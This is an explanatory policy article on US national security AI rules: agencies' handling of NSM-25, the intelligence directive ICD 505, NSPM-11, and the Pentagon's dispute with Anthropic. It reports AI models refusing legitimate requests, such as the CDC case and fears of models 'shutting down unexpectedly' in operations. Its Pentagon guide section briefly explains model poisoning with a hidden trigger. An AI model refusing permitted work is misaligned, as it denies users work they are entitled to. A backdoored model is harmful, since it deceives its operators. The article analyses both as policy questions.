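The order directed agencies to provide "all available exemptions" from any rule they could not change immediately. Under the framework, those exemptions were waivers. A Chief AI Officer could have read the instruction as encouragement to grant more waivers, but it created no new grounds for them, and no waiver could lift a ban.

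Trump's Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise the civilian rules, M-24-10, and OMB replaced them on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The order set no deadline for revising the framework, which stayed in force for another fourteen months.

After the 2024 election, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day, but that national security policy usually changes less between administrations than policy in other fields. It also thought that some of the memorandum's positions were consistent with those of the first Trump administration.

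### Whether the memorandum still bound officials

It is fairly clear that the memorandum legally remained in force while it was under review. A presidential directive stays in force until a president changes it, as the Justice Department concluded in 2000, and ordering a review does not change it. The White House also later complained that the memorandum had "burdened" the adoption of AI, which implies that it was still having some effect.

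It is harder to find out how officials treated the memorandum in practice. In April 2025 Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, said in the Just Security podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* that the memorandum was "still in place for now". Her guest, Joshua Geltzer, who had been legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, said that Trump's review presumably covered the memorandum, and described national security AI policy as in "wait and see mode". Both knew the subject well, but neither was still in government, so their comments are better evidence of the memorandum's legal status than of what agencies were doing about it.

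The memorandum required the Justice Department to produce its guidance by 22 April 2025. The department had to show the guidance first to the National Security Adviser, who in February was deciding whether to recommend scrapping the memorandum. The framework was also meant to be as consistent as possible with OMB's civilian rules, which OMB was rewriting. If the department waited for the new rules, it would have 19 days left before the deadline, but if it went ahead without them, it might have to start again. Delay would have breached the memorandum, but it would also have been a sensible way to avoid wasting work.

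Nobody had a strong reason to follow up with her. The National Security Adviser was supposed to receive the agencies' guidance, inventories, waiver notices and progress reports, so he was the most likely to notice if something was missing. But he might soon recommend rescinding the memorandum, so he was unlikely to make its deadlines a priority.

### The intelligence directive

PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026) describes a statute, separate from the memorandum, that requires the Director to create and update policies on how intelligence agencies buy, build and use AI. In May 2024, five months before the memorandum, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Director's office was preparing its first AI directive, with minimum standards for all 18 agencies. John Beieler, the intelligence community's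 AI chief, told the newspaper that August that he intended the rules to remain suitable no matter who was in charge.

The memorandum therefore affected the content of the directive more than the decision to write it. ODNI's first public response to the framework was interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks. The guidance, which ODNI disclosed in November 2024, recognised the framework's principles, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use of Foundation AI*.

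Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed the full directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 17 January 2025. The directive says it advances the goals of the memorandum and the framework. It requires the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer to write a common risk management framework that includes at least the 2024 bans and minimum practices. The officer can add restrictions in consultation with a council of the agencies' own Chief AI Officers.

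The directive was stronger than the White House framework in several ways:

- **Scope.** ICD 505 covers AI that any intelligence agency develops, buys or uses, including AI outside national security systems, where the framework's reach was unclear. Intelligence offices inside larger departments are exempt when the department supplies the tool, provided that they do not use it for intelligence and it does not run on intelligence networks.
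- **Free chatbots.** Most of the directive does not apply to unmodified AI that anyone can use without charge, but the bans and safeguards do. An analyst could not avoid a ban by using a public website.
- **Warnings.** The White House framework required a warning only on reports based solely on AI. ICD 505 requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the intelligence data they receive, for instance with a watermark. An analyst who rewrites one paragraph of an AI-written report would therefore still need to label it. Agencies can omit the label for operational or security reasons.
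- **Waivers.** Agencies have three days to report each waiver to the community's Chief AI Officer, who must make it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. That officer could see a pattern across several agencies that no single agency would notice.
- **Records.** Agencies must enter every AI model in a shared registry, with exceptions for especially sensitive ones, and audit their AI periodically.

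The directive also addresses the risk that a model might reveal classified information from its training data. If an agency has trained a model on top-secret reports and decides that the model could plausibly reproduce them, it must treat everything the model writes as top secret, even an invitation to a retirement party, unless the agency's classification guidance allows a lower marking. The caution is reasonable, since a sentence that looks harmless might contain a detail from a secret report. But the rule could also make a powerful model almost useless for routine work, so agencies have some incentive to keep models away from their most sensitive data.

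ICD 505 is firm evidence that ODNI gave the order, but much weaker evidence that agencies carried it out. Much of the directive requires officials to write further documents. The intelligence community's Chief AI Officer must produce the common risk framework, guidance on Americans' personal information, and advice on judging whether a model might reveal secrets. Another official must set standards for documenting training data. The directive sets no deadlines for this work. Agencies must keep inventories of restricted uses, but they have to show them to the Chief AI Officer only on request.

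### What ODNI kept after Trump took office

The best evidence of how serving officials regarded the memorandum is what ODNI kept when it amended its directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*. Some time after 20 January 2025, ODNI made "technical amendments" to the directive to reflect three of Trump's orders, including the one that revoked Executive Order 14110. The amendments removed the role that the directive, as first signed, gave the intelligence community's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in preventing bias and ensuring compliance with discrimination law. They left in place the references to the memorandum and the order to adopt its bans and safeguards.

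This suggests that ODNI still regarded the memorandum as a valid basis for its policy. But the amended text still mentions Chief AI Officers "mandated" under Executive Order 14110, which was no longer in force. The editors seem to have changed only the references to diversity programmes. So the amendment shows that ODNI did not cancel its AI rules after the change of government, but not that Trump's officials had considered them and decided to keep them.

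It is less certain whether the directive has remained in force since 5 June 2026. It relies on the National Security Act and other statutes, so it did not automatically end with the memorandum. But if it counts as "associated guidance", Trump rescinded it through NSPM-11. Even if he did not rescind it, the bans and safeguards it required agencies to adopt came from documents that he withdrew. NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their policies after the new governance rules come out, which should settle the question.

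### The Pentagon and the National Security Agency

The Pentagon reported in 2024 that it was developing guidance on the minimum practices. Its most detailed public document from 2025, version 2 of the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), covers the narrower subject of cybersecurity risk. The department issued it on 14 July 2025, a week before the progress reports were due.

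The guide adapts the Pentagon's existing security process to AI. The people responsible for a system first identify its purpose and the information it handles. They then decide how much protection it needs against leaks, tampering and loss of service, and choose measures from a standard list for national security systems. A senior official reviews the evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and staff keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

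Much of the guide lists attacks specific to AI and possible defences. In "model poisoning", for example, an attacker changes the training data so that a model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears. A poisoned image-recognition model might identify tanks correctly in every test but miss any tank with a certain mark painted on its roof. The guide's defences include restricting access to the training environment and monitoring the training.

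The guide's reference list includes dozens of laws, orders and manuals, but neither NSM-25 nor the framework. The Pentagon may simply have based the guide on its own cybersecurity instructions, which are older than the memorandum. It was probably not trying to avoid Biden's policies, because the list includes his 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. The omission does not show that the Pentagon ignored the memorandum elsewhere.

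The guide is a poor substitute for the governance guidance that was due in April 2025. DoD describes it as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, within existing policy. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in use, although organisations should apply it in their annual reviews. It also leaves how well an AI system should perform to a separate set of tools, even though a system that is secure against hackers could still wrongly flag thousands of travellers.

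The NSA's director had until 23 March 2025 to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems. Almost four months after that deadline, the only NSA document in the reference list of the Pentagon's guide to AI cybersecurity was a 2020 manual on wiping and destroying storage devices. This suggests the NSA's guidance may not have been available, since the Pentagon runs many of those systems and its guide would be a natural place to cite it.

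The NSA may have missed the deadline. It may instead have issued classified rules that the Pentagon did not want to mention in a public guide, although the guide cites some documents that only people with a government access card can open. Or the Pentagon may have overlooked the guidance. The memorandum allowed the NSA to issue "guidance and/or direction" and did not require it to publish either.

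### Homeland Security, Justice, Energy and State

The Department of Homeland Security announced its January 2025 directive about 83 days after the memorandum, more than three months before the deadline for agency guidance. Because the directive followed a 2023 policy, the memorandum may not have been the main reason for it.

The Justice Department had to issue guidance to its own components, including the FBI, by 22 April 2025. It also had to advise intelligence agencies on the constitutional questions raised by buying and using AI. This advice mattered more to people outside government because it concerned what agencies could do with models trained on Americans' information, but the White House set no deadline for it.

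The Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Treasury also did not have to send the President a progress report. ODNI's report would have covered their intelligence offices, but not the rest of their work under the memorandum. This was odd, since Justice and Homeland Security are responsible for much of the policing, border control and domestic surveillance that worried the framework's critics. Both still had to send the National Security Adviser inventories of their high-impact uses.

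The Department of Energy had to report its progress and write guidance for its own national security systems. Its tests of AI models for nuclear risks examined what outsiders might do with a model, so they do not show that the department had put safeguards on its own AI.

The State Department had to give the White House a strategy on international norms by 21 February 2025, guidance by 22 April and a progress report by 21 July. By July, Marco Rubio was Secretary of State, acting National Security Adviser and acting head of the Agency for International Development. The memorandum required both organisations to report to the President through the National Security Adviser, so Rubio would have been responsible for both submitting and receiving the two reports. The Agency for International Development had stopped running foreign aid programmes three weeks before its report was due.

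### Work left undone and work done in secret

The memorandum did not require an independent check of the progress reports. Inspectors general could have examined the work under their own powers, but Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general 92 days after the memorandum was issued. ICD 505 requires intelligence agencies to audit their AI and to let their staff review the results, so there may be audits that the public cannot see.

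Outsiders can sometimes tell whether an agency missed a task or completed it in secret by checking what the White House required it to publish. The clearest example is the framework's rule that departments publish yearly totals of their waivers, as appropriate. A total is unlikely to reveal a secret, so if a department used high-impact AI but never published one, that would suggest it had missed the task. An unpublished progress report would be almost no evidence that the department had failed to write one.

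Agencies' work on governance guidance is harder to judge because they had to publish it only "to the extent feasible and appropriate" and could put sensitive parts in a classified annex. A department that published nothing might have written secret guidance, decided that even an unclassified summary was inappropriate, or done no work at all. But ODNI published fourteen pages of rules for spy agencies, so it is difficult to argue that a department's entire policy had to stay secret.

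The working group could have met every deadline for its purchasing recommendations without leaving a public record, because the council that received them did not have to act on them. New regulations that credited the group would have shown that it had done some work.

Congress could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking each agency which tasks it completed and when. Agencies could answer with a list of dates, which would reveal little about secret programmes. But the dates would not show whether the safeguards had changed how agencies used AI, because an agency can issue guidance on time and keep using a faulty tool. The high-impact inventories and waiver notices would be better evidence of such changes.

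## Rescission and replacement by NSPM-11 in June 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It withdrew the 2024 memorandum and framework immediately, but left officials to write most of the replacement rules later. Its firmest demands are on companies that sell AI to the government. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, both connect these demands to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Both are now fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

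### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to write "any lawful use" into all of the department's contracts for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company that accepts this term cannot forbid any use that the law allows.

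The clause appeals to a military customer because officers do not have to study each supplier's terms before an operation, and every supplier works under the same rule. But what is lawful can change after a company has signed. The framework and its nine bans were still in force that January. A company could have accepted the clause because it thought the bans made its own restrictions unnecessary, but Trump withdrew the bans in June.

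US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a danger at first, and its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in place, after 18 months of vetting. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, when the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

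Anthropic was trying to set two limits by contract that Biden's officials had chosen not to impose in the framework. The White House had left autonomous weapons to Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which does not prohibit them. The framework's ban on tracking people covered only tracking "based solely on" their exercise of rights, so an agency that tracked everyone, regardless of their opinions, might not have violated it.

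### The arguments over the two limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic was concerned that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

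To illustrate what the company meant with an invented example, suppose officials may lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and purchases, and an analyst needs two hours to turn one person's records into a profile. A hundred analysts, each working 2,000 hours a year, would produce 100,000 profiles a year. A thousand copies of a model that takes ten seconds per profile would produce 8.64 million a day, enough to cover every American adult in about a month. Each profile might be as lawful as before, so a promise to use AI only lawfully does not replace the limit once set by the time analysts needed.

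Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to letting a supplier set limits on these uses. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

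Michael's objection is persuasive for weapons, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. It is much less persuasive for surveillance, where a project to profile millions of people takes weeks to set up, leaving time to renegotiate a contract or find another supplier.

### The designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that someone might use to spy on or sabotage government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its models without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, and the government responded with four measures.

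| Measure | What it did | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | A California court blocked it |
| Hegseth's order of 27 February | Barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | The same court blocked it |
| Hegseth's designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | The same court set it aside on 27 August |
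| Hegseth's exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law | Removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems, including where contractors had built it in | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under the 2018 law. The company estimated that the measures challenged in California could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended those measures in March. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

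### Why two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Under section 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. The Pentagon's evidence consisted mainly of a four-page memorandum by Michael, who wrote that the military would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic might disable the model during operations. By August the government accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company.

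The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that officials had acted to punish Anthropic for criticising them, in breach of the First Amendment. Lin pointed to their inconsistent behaviour. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security just before he declared it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

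A defender of the Pentagon could answer that a customer may badly need a product and still distrust its maker, and that a supplier's control matters most in that situation. But Michael's email suggests that the Pentagon's real objection was to the missing contract clause. The email is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a new clause would not stop a saboteur.

Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges saw the case roughly that way. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas held that the law requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does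 it".

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed over free speech. After examining the same events, one court found retaliation and the other found a failed negotiation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

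### Whether a supplier could stop a military operation

According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas accepted that Hegseth had raised a "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". This might happen in several ways, and the evidence for them differs.

Lin found it undisputed that once the Pentagon has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. Anthropic also cannot update an installed model incrementally. It has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone relies on it.

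Katsas replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". If each new version were less willing to help, testers could reject it, but the military would be left with an ageing model while its rivals adopted newer ones. The military would therefore still depend on its supplier, though the effects would be slow enough to give a department time to change suppliers.

A model might also refuse a task that nobody thought to test. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude rejected some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A refusal in combat would be far more serious. But any model with built-in safeguards can refuse a legitimate request, and a clause allowing all lawful uses would not change how a model behaves. The answer is to test models on realistic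 missions and keep a substitute ready.

Supporters of the government put more weight on control than on faults in the software. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had discounted the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Anthropic had offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, and Lin left the Pentagon free to choose one. The cases are therefore mostly about how far the government may go in penalising a company that refuses.

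On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably take the case. Morse based this on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

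### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 while both cases were in progress. It sets out a policy under four headings, which the White House calls pillars.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to look for missions where AI can help, remove unnecessary barriers, and make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". They must also maintain "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that this applies to the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as well as the military.

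**Adaptation.** Agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI from suppliers "large and small" to their needs. They may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and should share what they build with other agencies where possible. Open-source models have a particular advantage after the Anthropic dispute, because a company can't take back a model an agency has downloaded.

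**Assurance.** NSPM-11 requires AI to have four qualities and defines each one. Software that finds tanks for a drone, for example, is *reliable* if it finds them under the conditions its makers specified, and *robust* if it still works in smoke or snow. It is *steerable* if its makers can shape its internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, such as finding tanks while ignoring ambulances. It is *controllable* if people can monitor what it does and correct it. NSPM-11 sets no minimum score for any of these qualities, so the value of the definitions depends on the tests that officials write.

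Commanders and agency heads are responsible for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law. Agencies may not develop or use American AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

### The bar on vendor control

The assurance pillar also contains a rule that Nguyen summarises as "no 'kill switches'". Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

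Read literally, this is a strict test, because it concerns what a company could do, regardless of what it intends. A model running on the Pentagon's own closed network would probably pass, but one running on the supplier's computers would probably fail, because the supplier could turn them off. Yet the White House lets agencies meet the rule "through contractual clauses", so an agency could comply with a contract that forbids the supplier to shut down a system but leaves it able to do so.

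The rule would also cover ordinary maintenance if officials applied it carelessly. A supplier that finds a security hole may want to repair it immediately, but it is unclear whether the repair would be a "material" change, and waiting for approval could leave the system open to attack. Contracts could address this by approving urgent repairs in advance.

It is less certain that the rule forbids limits like Anthropic's. NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". A contract term against mass surveillance gives a company a legal right to object, but Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own. An official could still argue that the right to object is itself a "capability to prevent use". The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's essays describes NSPM-11 as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. That is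 a plausible account of the memorandum's purpose, but it goes beyond the text.

### Ending contracts and granting exceptions

Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They may end a contract for default, meaning the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no proof of fault. The rule extends to subcontractors, so a company that built its logistics software on a barred supplier's model might have to replace the model to keep its own contract.

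Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) highlights this provision for the firm's clients and expects the pillars to become contract requirements. Until they do, companies will find it hard to know what to avoid, because the pillars mostly impose duties on agencies, such as adopting AI quickly, and a company can't easily act inconsistently with an agency's duty. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that a single refusal is not enough, but an official could count the same restriction in ten contracts as either one decision or ten.

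An agency may keep a barred supplier for up to a year if national security requires it. Possible reasons include urgent operations, testing and the sharing of intelligence on threats. The agency head must personally report each exception to the President's science adviser and the National Security Adviser within 30 days. NSPM-11 does not state whether the agency can renew an exception.

These exceptions let an agency keep buying from a company the government no longer favours. They resemble the waivers in Biden's framework, including the one-year limit, but those waivers let an agency skip a safeguard, such as a test. NSPM-11's public text has no procedure for skipping safeguards because it does not list them.

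Horowitz asks how the United States gains if it loses the talent and technology of a leading AI company. The provision is also in tension with the aim of avoiding dependence on one supplier. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House. Ending one of eight contracts does little harm if the models are interchangeable, but considerable harm if the excluded model is the best at finding software flaws. The exception for "mission-critical applications" could cover such a case, but using it would show other companies that the government will tolerate restrictions from a supplier it can't replace.

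### What section 3(f) ended

In a single sentence, Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was clearly associated guidance, since NSM-25 had ordered it. It is less clear how far the phrase extends to rules agencies had written for themselves, such as the intelligence directive ICD 505.

Agencies were to revise their own policies only after new guidance came out. An official checking on 6 June whether her agency's testing rules still applied would have had to decide whether they were "associated" with the memorandum. If they were, she would have had no replacement for about three months. The White House could have avoided this gap by keeping the framework's safeguards in place until the new policy was ready.

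### Old and new rules compared

| Subject | 2024 memorandum and framework | Public text of NSPM-11 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, plus any that departments added | Censoring speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped; speech and surveillance kept in another form |
| Nuclear decisions | Ban on using AI to remove the human in the loop | No mention | Dropped, though a 2024 statute still states a policy |
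| High-impact safeguards | A list of uses and minimum practices | General duties to test AI and keep it controllable | Left to later policy |
| Chief AI Officers | One in every covered agency | No mention; commanders and agency heads are accountable | Left to later policy |
| Inventories | Yearly list of high-impact uses for the National Security Adviser | No mention; new policy must include "reporting requirements" | Left to later policy |
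| Waivers | Lifted safeguards for up to a year, renewable | Let agencies keep barred suppliers for up to a year | Old kind dropped; new kind has another purpose |
| Public reporting | Waiver totals, added bans and some oversight reports | None on how agencies use AI | Dropped unless later policy restores it |
| Model testing | Voluntary tests for dangerous abilities; agencies tested their own tools | Common test methods and a test range for agencies' tools | Agency testing kept; dangerous abilities left to other orders |
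| Allies | Strategy on international norms; study of joint development | Strategy on sharing findings about foreign AI threats | Kept in a narrower form |

NSPM-11's ban on censorship is in some ways stricter than Biden's. Biden's framework forbade only "unlawfully" suppressing speech, while NSPM-11 omits that qualifier and covers developing AI as well as using it. An intelligence agency that uses AI to check former officers' memoirs for secrets might seem to violate the new ban. Officials will presumably not consider that lawful review censorship, but NSPM-11 does not define the word.

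The surveillance ban is weaker than it appears. Like several of the 2024 bans, it forbids only what is already illegal, so it would not stop the project that uses lawfully bought records to profile every American adult. It also covers only "American AI technologies". The White House may have meant this phrase to refer to national values, but read literally, the ban does not apply when an agency uses a foreign open-source model.

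The term "ideological bias" is new, and it could affect the framework's existing bias checks. Suppose a face recognition tool makes five times as many errors for one ethnic group, and engineers retrain it until the error rates are equal. Most people would say this removes a bias, but an official who associates such work with diversity programmes might fear that it counts as embedding an ideological bias and skip the check. Limiting the definition to political slant in a model's answers would avoid this problem.

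Under NSPM-11, an agency using the tool that flags travellers as possible terrorists must test it and be able to correct it, but no public rule for national security systems now requires a written comparison of benefits and risks or a check for unequal error rates. If the later policy closely follows OMB's civilian rules, the agency will again have to assess the tool's impact, train its operators and monitor its results. These requirements may not return if officials decide that the civilian rules don't suit intelligence work.

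### How critics and supporters read it

The White House says NSPM-11 corrects an "outdated document". Its complaint about dependence on single suppliers is unfair because the 2024 memorandum called for easier purchasing from companies new to government. The White House does not identify the "ideological mandates" it objects to, but it may mean the checks for bias, which were a small part of the framework.

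EPIC objects that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to rights and gives agencies little information on how to protect them. This is accurate for the public text, which says AI must be consistent with civil liberties but does not specify which tools to test or whom to consult. The criticism may prove premature if the new governance policy supplies those details, but the White House chose to withdraw the old ones before replacing them.

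EPIC also worries about the references to the privacy of "American citizens", because the Constitution protects noncitizens in the United States too. A presidential directive can't reduce those rights, and the same pillar refers to constitutional protections without limiting them to citizens. But an analyst deciding how carefully to handle a permanent resident's messages might still think the directive protects only citizens. Biden's framework, by contrast, included safeguards for AI used on asylum seekers and foreign travellers.

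Horowitz sees "more continuity than change". He considers human responsibility the right basis for governing military AI and finds it in both documents. He also thinks updating the weapons directive makes sense because the technology is moving so fast. His judgement fits the provisions on adoption, computing and talent, where Trump's orders often continue Biden's under other names, but it fits the safeguards less well. Holding a commander responsible after a tool wrongly flags thousands of people is different from making her agency test it first, and the 2024 rules required both.

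His main doubt is about implementation. He writes that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and that this White House has shown that it believes in executive power without constraints. This objection is serious because NSPM-11 places responsibility inside the chain of command and creates no outside check. But the 2024 framework also relied on agencies to police themselves, so it had much the same weakness under any president inclined to ignore it.

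Nguyen is more favourable. He sees NSPM-11 as an attempt by agencies to manage their dependence on technology they did not design and cannot replicate, rather than as deregulation or acceleration. On his account, Biden sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, while Trump brings testing inside the security agencies and makes it a condition of the contract. This overstates the contrast, because Biden's framework also required agencies to test the tools they used. NSPM-11 builds on that testing, and its plan for common methods and a shared test range could improve it.

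Nguyen is more persuasive when he argues that NSPM-11 settles who should control an installed system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do. He lists the AI company, the executive branch, the courts and Congress as candidates, and prefers Congress.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first" to speed first. This description understates how strongly Biden had pushed for speed, but the article is right about which provisions Trump left out. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomes the plans for updated military policies and more technical staff. Both plans depend on work that was not due until the autumn.

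### What was due in September and October 2026

It is not publicly clear how much of that work officials finished. As of early December 2026, the governance policy, the updated Directive 3000.09, and the October strategy and test methods do not appear to have been published, though some may exist in classified or internal form.

| Due | Task | What the public could expect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | No stated duty to publish |
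| 3 September | Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | No stated duty, but the 2023 version is public |
| 3 September | Classified annex | Nothing |
| 3 September | Roadmap for computing and a test range | No stated duty to publish |
| 3 October | Revised purchasing procedures | No stated duty to publish |
| 3 October | Strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | Publication after White House review |
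| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | Publication "where appropriate", after review |
| 3 October | Exchanges through which agencies share data and models | No stated duty to publish |
| 3 October | Training curriculum, and first steps towards a reserve of outside AI experts | No stated duty to publish |

The absence of the weapons directive is the most informative, because the Pentagon published the last version and has no obvious need to hide its general policy. Officials may be late, or they may have decided to keep the new text internal. The absence of the risk strategy and test methods is less informative, because NSPM-11 requires a White House review before publication and sets no time limit for it. Agencies could have submitted both on 3 October and still be waiting.

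A week after ordering the governance policy, Trump replaced the 1990 directive that the Committee on National Security Systems, one of the two bodies writing the policy, had operated under. The committee sets security rules for national security systems across government. Trump re-established it through NSPM-12, as HSToday reports in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. The committee then had 83 days to write AI rules while reorganising itself.

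The contents of the annex are secret, but one definition in NSPM-11 may offer a small hint. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as how agencies detect and recover from failures and attacks, but never uses the term elsewhere in its public text. The annex may contain orders on the subject, or the definition may be left over from an earlier draft.

### Attempts to write limits into law

Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Nguyen wants Congress to go further and write the main parts of NSPM-11 into defence and intelligence legislation, including the new weapons rules once they exist, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and money for independent testing.

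Copying the surveillance ban into law would achieve little, because the ban covers only surveillance that is already unlawful. Congress would have to describe the conduct it wants to stop. For example, it could prohibit agencies from using AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data without a court order or a specific investigation. That would cover the month-long profiling project and still let agents investigate a suspect.

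Such a law would also do much to ease the dispute over contracts. An "any lawful use" clause stops covering a use as soon as Congress bans it, so a company would not need its own restriction on that use, and the Pentagon would not have to accept a limit set by a supplier. This would help only with uses that Congress can agree to ban, and a company might still want to refuse others.

Senator Slotkin's bill took this approach. Besides nuclear launch, it addressed autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the two subjects of the Anthropic dispute. Neither her bill nor the military AI rules in the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act are law.

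Autonomous weapons are harder to legislate for than surveillance. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval could cover defences against incoming missiles, whose crews may have only seconds to act. Congress could exempt defensive systems, or require a person to approve attacks on people but not on missiles. It would also be legislating without having seen the Pentagon's revised directive. Horowitz points out that the directive's contents were unknown when Trump ordered the revision.

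Congress could separately clarify the 2018 supply chain law by defining "manipulate" to require deception or hostile intent, as Henderson thought the law already did. A Secretary could then still refuse to buy from a company that insists on restrictions, but could not label the company a security risk for that reason alone. If Congress preferred the majority's reading, it could at least require officials to hear from an American company before excluding it, except in a real emergency.
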